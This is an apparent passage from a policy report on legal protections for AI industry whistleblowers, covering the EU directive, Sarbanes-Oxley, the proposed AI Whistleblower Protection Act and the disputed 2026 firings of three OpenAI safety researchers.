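The European Union's whistleblower directive has covered breaches of the AI Act since August 2026. It protects contractors and job applicants as well as employees. It also protects their relatives, which LawAI thinks would help in the San Francisco area, where both partners in a couple often work in AI. The EU's AI Office also runs a reporting channel. The AI Act requires makers of the riskiest models to evaluate them, so a test that is optional in California might be compulsory in Europe.

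The directive can even protect someone who goes to the press, for example if officials fail to act within a set time or the danger to the public is imminent. But it works through the employment laws of European countries, so an engineer in Paris could rely on it, while a colleague in San Francisco who sent the same document to the AI Office might get little help if Larkfield fired her.

American federal law gives extra protection to employees of listed companies. Anthropic became a listed company in November 2026. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 protects employees who report fraud against shareholders to a supervisor, a federal agency or Congress. If Larkfield were listed and its prospectus said that it tested every model, the engineer could report that statement as misleading. If the prospectus said nothing about testing, Sarbanes-Oxley probably wouldn't help her.

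The Sarbanes-Oxley Act wouldn't protect an insider who talked to a reporter. Boeing fired two auditors who had spoken to a Seattle newspaper about weaknesses in its financial controls. In 2011 a federal appeals court whose rulings bind California's federal courts held that the Act doesn't cover leaks to the media.

A new whistleblower law may also protect fewer people than its first users expect. Gitau and colleagues report that the Labor Department dismissed more than 1,000 of the first 1,600 Sarbanes-Oxley cases, many of them because the employee worked for a private subsidiary of the listed company. Congress amended the law in 2010 to cover subsidiaries.

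### Three firings at OpenAI

On 1 October 2026 *The Wall Street Journal* reported that OpenAI had dismissed three members of its safety staff. According to *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026), Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni had worked on the company's investigation of the Hugging Face attack, and Jasmine Wang was a programme manager.

OpenAI first said the three had mishandled sensitive information outside its procedures. A week later they published a four-page letter disputing this, and the company responded in stronger terms. CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers* (2026) quotes OpenAI's statement that a "thorough investigation" had found violations of clear policies. According to BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI researchers say they were fired over safety warnings* (2026), OpenAI also said the investigation had uncovered a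 "significant breach of trust" beyond what the three had disclosed. The company said it had never fired anyone for raising concerns and praised the three for their willingness to challenge ideas.

The table gives the researchers' side, drawn from Forlini, ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) and a commentary by three of OpenAI's critics.

| | What they say OpenAI told them | How they answer |
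|---|---|---|
| Korbak | He had communicated with METR in the wrong way | Talking to METR was his job, as OpenAI's technical contact for its investigation |
| Balesni | He had spoken too much to outside safety organisations | He was working on an agreement between labs to keep models' reasoning readable, and removed sensitive details before sharing anything |
| Wang | She had opened an executive's email | She had the access from earlier recruiting work, had asked for its removal, opened the email by accident and reported it within minutes |

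The letter also denies that the three leaked concerns about OpenAI's Astra model to *The Information*, a technology news site. Korbak says he heard the reason for his dismissal only in conversation, before a security guard walked him out.

OpenAI hasn't said publicly what information the three mishandled or who received it. Nolan cites a Bloomberg report that some of it concerned the architecture of OpenAI's infrastructure, which a company could reasonably want to protect. Nothing public shows that it concerned an incident OpenAI was hiding. Both sides could also be partly right. An employee can break a real rule while doing work that executives dislike, and an employer can enforce the rule against that employee but not against others. An outsider would need to know how OpenAI had treated other people who broke the rule to rule this out.

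OpenAI had faced a similar accusation before, from Leopold Aschenbrenner, whom it fired in 2024. According to his account, which Mowshowitz relays in *OpenAI #8*, the company told him that he had leaked information by sharing a planning document with outside researchers. He said that he had first removed anything confidential. He had already received an official warning for sending the board a memo about weak security, and he said OpenAI told him that the memo was why it was firing him instead of warning him again. If so, even telling the company's own directors was risky.

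In their letter, Korbak, Balesni and Wang feared that OpenAI would use their dismissals to end METR's work there or to give auditors much less access. OpenAI didn't end METR's work, and in November it signed its agreements with METR and the other evaluators, but the limits in those agreements make the fear about access look reasonable.

### Whether the three were whistleblowers

Charlie Bullock, a policy director at LawAI, doubted that the law would protect the three. In a post that Nolan quotes, he said that California protects whistleblowers who go to the government or to someone inside the company, but not those who go to private groups or the press. He added that the law "probably shouldn't" protect disclosures to outside safety organisations. He posted this before the three had told their side, and he withheld judgement on whether OpenAI had treated them fairly.

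But the researchers' main defence is that OpenAI had asked them to talk to outsiders. If that's true, they were doing their jobs rather than whistleblowing, which may leave them with even less protection, because California employers can generally dismiss staff without giving a reason.

In *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* (2026), Alex Turner, Amber Scorah and Karl Koch see the firings as evidence against voluntary oversight. Between them, they have worked inside a leading lab and helped AI whistleblowers. They note that OpenAI signed the White House accord only two days before it fired a contact for one of its outside evaluators. They argue that a lab under a voluntary regime shares what it wants and hides the rest, and that OpenAI's slow disclosures over the summer give the public little reason to take its word about the firings.

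OpenAI's poor record on disclosure doesn't establish what three particular employees did in September. Turner, Scorah and Koch have a stronger argument about the people who stayed. If OpenAI won't say which disclosures it forbade, a cautious employee will share much less than the rules allow and may stop answering evaluators' questions. This would happen even if the company had been right to fire all three.

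The argument also doesn't really answer Bullock. A legal right to send confidential documents to any private group would be very broad, because anyone can call an organisation a safety group. Legislators could instead protect honest conversations with evaluators the lab invited in. LawAI notes that SB 53 doesn't protect the evaluators either, so an evaluator who reported a lab to the state could lose access to the lab.

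### The AI Whistleblower Protection Act

Senator Chuck Grassley, an Iowa Republican, introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025 with support from both parties. It would protect current and former employees and contractors who report a "substantial and specific danger" to public safety, public health or national security, even if nobody has broken the law. They could tell a manager, a regulator, the attorney general or any member of Congress. A worker who won a retaliation case could get her job back with double back pay. A lab could not use a confidentiality agreement or forced arbitration to take away these protections.

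The bill has no threshold of 50 people or $1 billion, so Larkfield's engineer would have a much better case. But the bill covers a danger only if the company has failed "to appropriately respond" to it. Larkfield could say that it had run a shorter test instead, and she would have to argue that this wasn't enough. Gitau and colleagues want Congress to delete the phrase because no similar federal law contains it. They work with the AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), a nonprofit that Koch runs.

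Gitau and colleagues support the bill but find several other gaps. It covers breaches of federal law but not state law, so an employee who reported a breach of SB 53 would also need to show a substantial danger. It leaves out METR's staff and other outside evaluators. It does nothing for employees on work visas, who can lose the right to stay in the country if they lose their job. It also sets no fine, and they suggest one of up to 1% of worldwide revenue, which for Anthropic would be about $670 million at its third-quarter rate.

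Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026), in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*, worry that employees may stay silent because they don't know the bill would make secrecy agreements unenforceable against whistleblowers. The Securities and Exchange Commission already bars companies from imposing agreements that would discourage people from reporting to it, even if nobody obeys them, and one company paid an $18 million penalty. Sayidali and colleagues want the same rule for AI and a sentence stating that taking back an employee's equity counts as retaliation. Kokotajlo risked nearly $2 million in equity by refusing to sign OpenAI's exit agreement.

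Koch also helped write LawAI's analysis of SB 53, so the bill has fewer critics than the number of papers suggests. The events at OpenAI in 2024 are good evidence for their points about equity and secrecy agreements.

The bill does not appear to have become law by early December 2026. Its best chance was the annual defence bill, to which Grassley and Senator Chris Coons, a Democrat, proposed adding nearly identical protections in June. POGO (2026), a group that monitors the federal government, reports that the House passed its version by 216 to 212 in July, but the Senate voted against bringing its own version to the floor. The amendment may therefore never get a vote of its own. *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate* (Cooper and Burke, 2026) compared the two texts in mid-October, when they were still separate. Negotiators could still add the protections to the final text or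 leave them out.

### Whether the law should protect a call to a reporter

Labs have good reasons to object to a legal right to go to the press. An employee may not realise that a harmless-looking diagram would help someone steal a model, and nobody can take the diagram back once a newspaper has printed it. Even Sunny Gandhi of Encode, which co-sponsored SB 53 and had publicly accused OpenAI of intimidation, told San Francisco Public Press that if the law protected too many people, more of them would use it unfairly against companies.

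OpenAI also says that its safety work requires "a high degree of trust". If researchers expect a colleague to leak their tentative worries, they may stop writing them down, as some staff reportedly did over Helion. Managers may also tell fewer people about risky projects, so fewer people could notice a danger.

But if the law never protects a call to a reporter, an employee has no safe way to raise a problem when the official routes fail. Gitau and colleagues propose protecting public disclosure when the employee has already reported the problem and nobody has acted within a reasonable time, when the danger is serious and imminent, or when she reasonably believes that reporting the problem would be futile or lead to retaliation or a cover-up. They would exclude classified information.

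The first two conditions seem reasonable, and the European directive already has similar ones. The third is much looser, because after the firings at OpenAI almost any safety researcher could claim to fear retaliation. Congress could also limit protection to what the public needs to know. Larkfield's engineer could then reveal that the company had skipped a test and explain what she feared, but not hand over the model's design. This would address much of the objection about trade secrets, though a jury might struggle to decide which details the public needed.

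### What support groups can replace

A few researchers are powerful enough to speak publicly without much help. Curi (2026) reports in *Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion* that competition for talent has pushed some pay packages into the hundreds of millions of dollars and given top researchers great influence over their employers. Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 and publicly attacked its safety practices, and several colleagues still working there endorsed his concerns. A contractor who labels data for $30 an hour lacks that influence, and readers would have less reason to believe her.

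A reporter can check an insider's story against documents and other people's accounts, as Piper did with the exit agreements. The reporter can also keep the insider's name out of print and bring the story to people who have never heard of the insider, including officials.

Support groups can supply part of this. AIWI connects insiders with specialist lawyers, some of whom work for free, and offers legal defence grants. Its Third Opinion service lets employees question independent experts anonymously without revealing confidential information. Larkfield's engineer could ask whether skipping a certain kind of test was dangerous, but the experts couldn't confirm that Larkfield had skipped it. The Signals Network, another nonprofit, also supports technology whistleblowers.

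These services might have helped Aschenbrenner understand his legal position before he wrote to the board. But they don't publish investigations, and a lawyer's best advice will often be to say nothing in public. An insider who follows that advice may keep her job, but the public may not find out what she knows.

Secure tip lines can hide where a message came from, but the source may still be identifiable if few people knew the information. Government tip lines carry a further risk because SB 53 doesn't require the attorney general to keep a whistleblower's identity confidential. Many newsrooms run their own encrypted tip lines, and some of the documents they receive will be forged, trivial or incomprehensible. A newsroom that has laid off its AI reporter can keep its tip line open at almost no cost, but a source might wait months for a reply.
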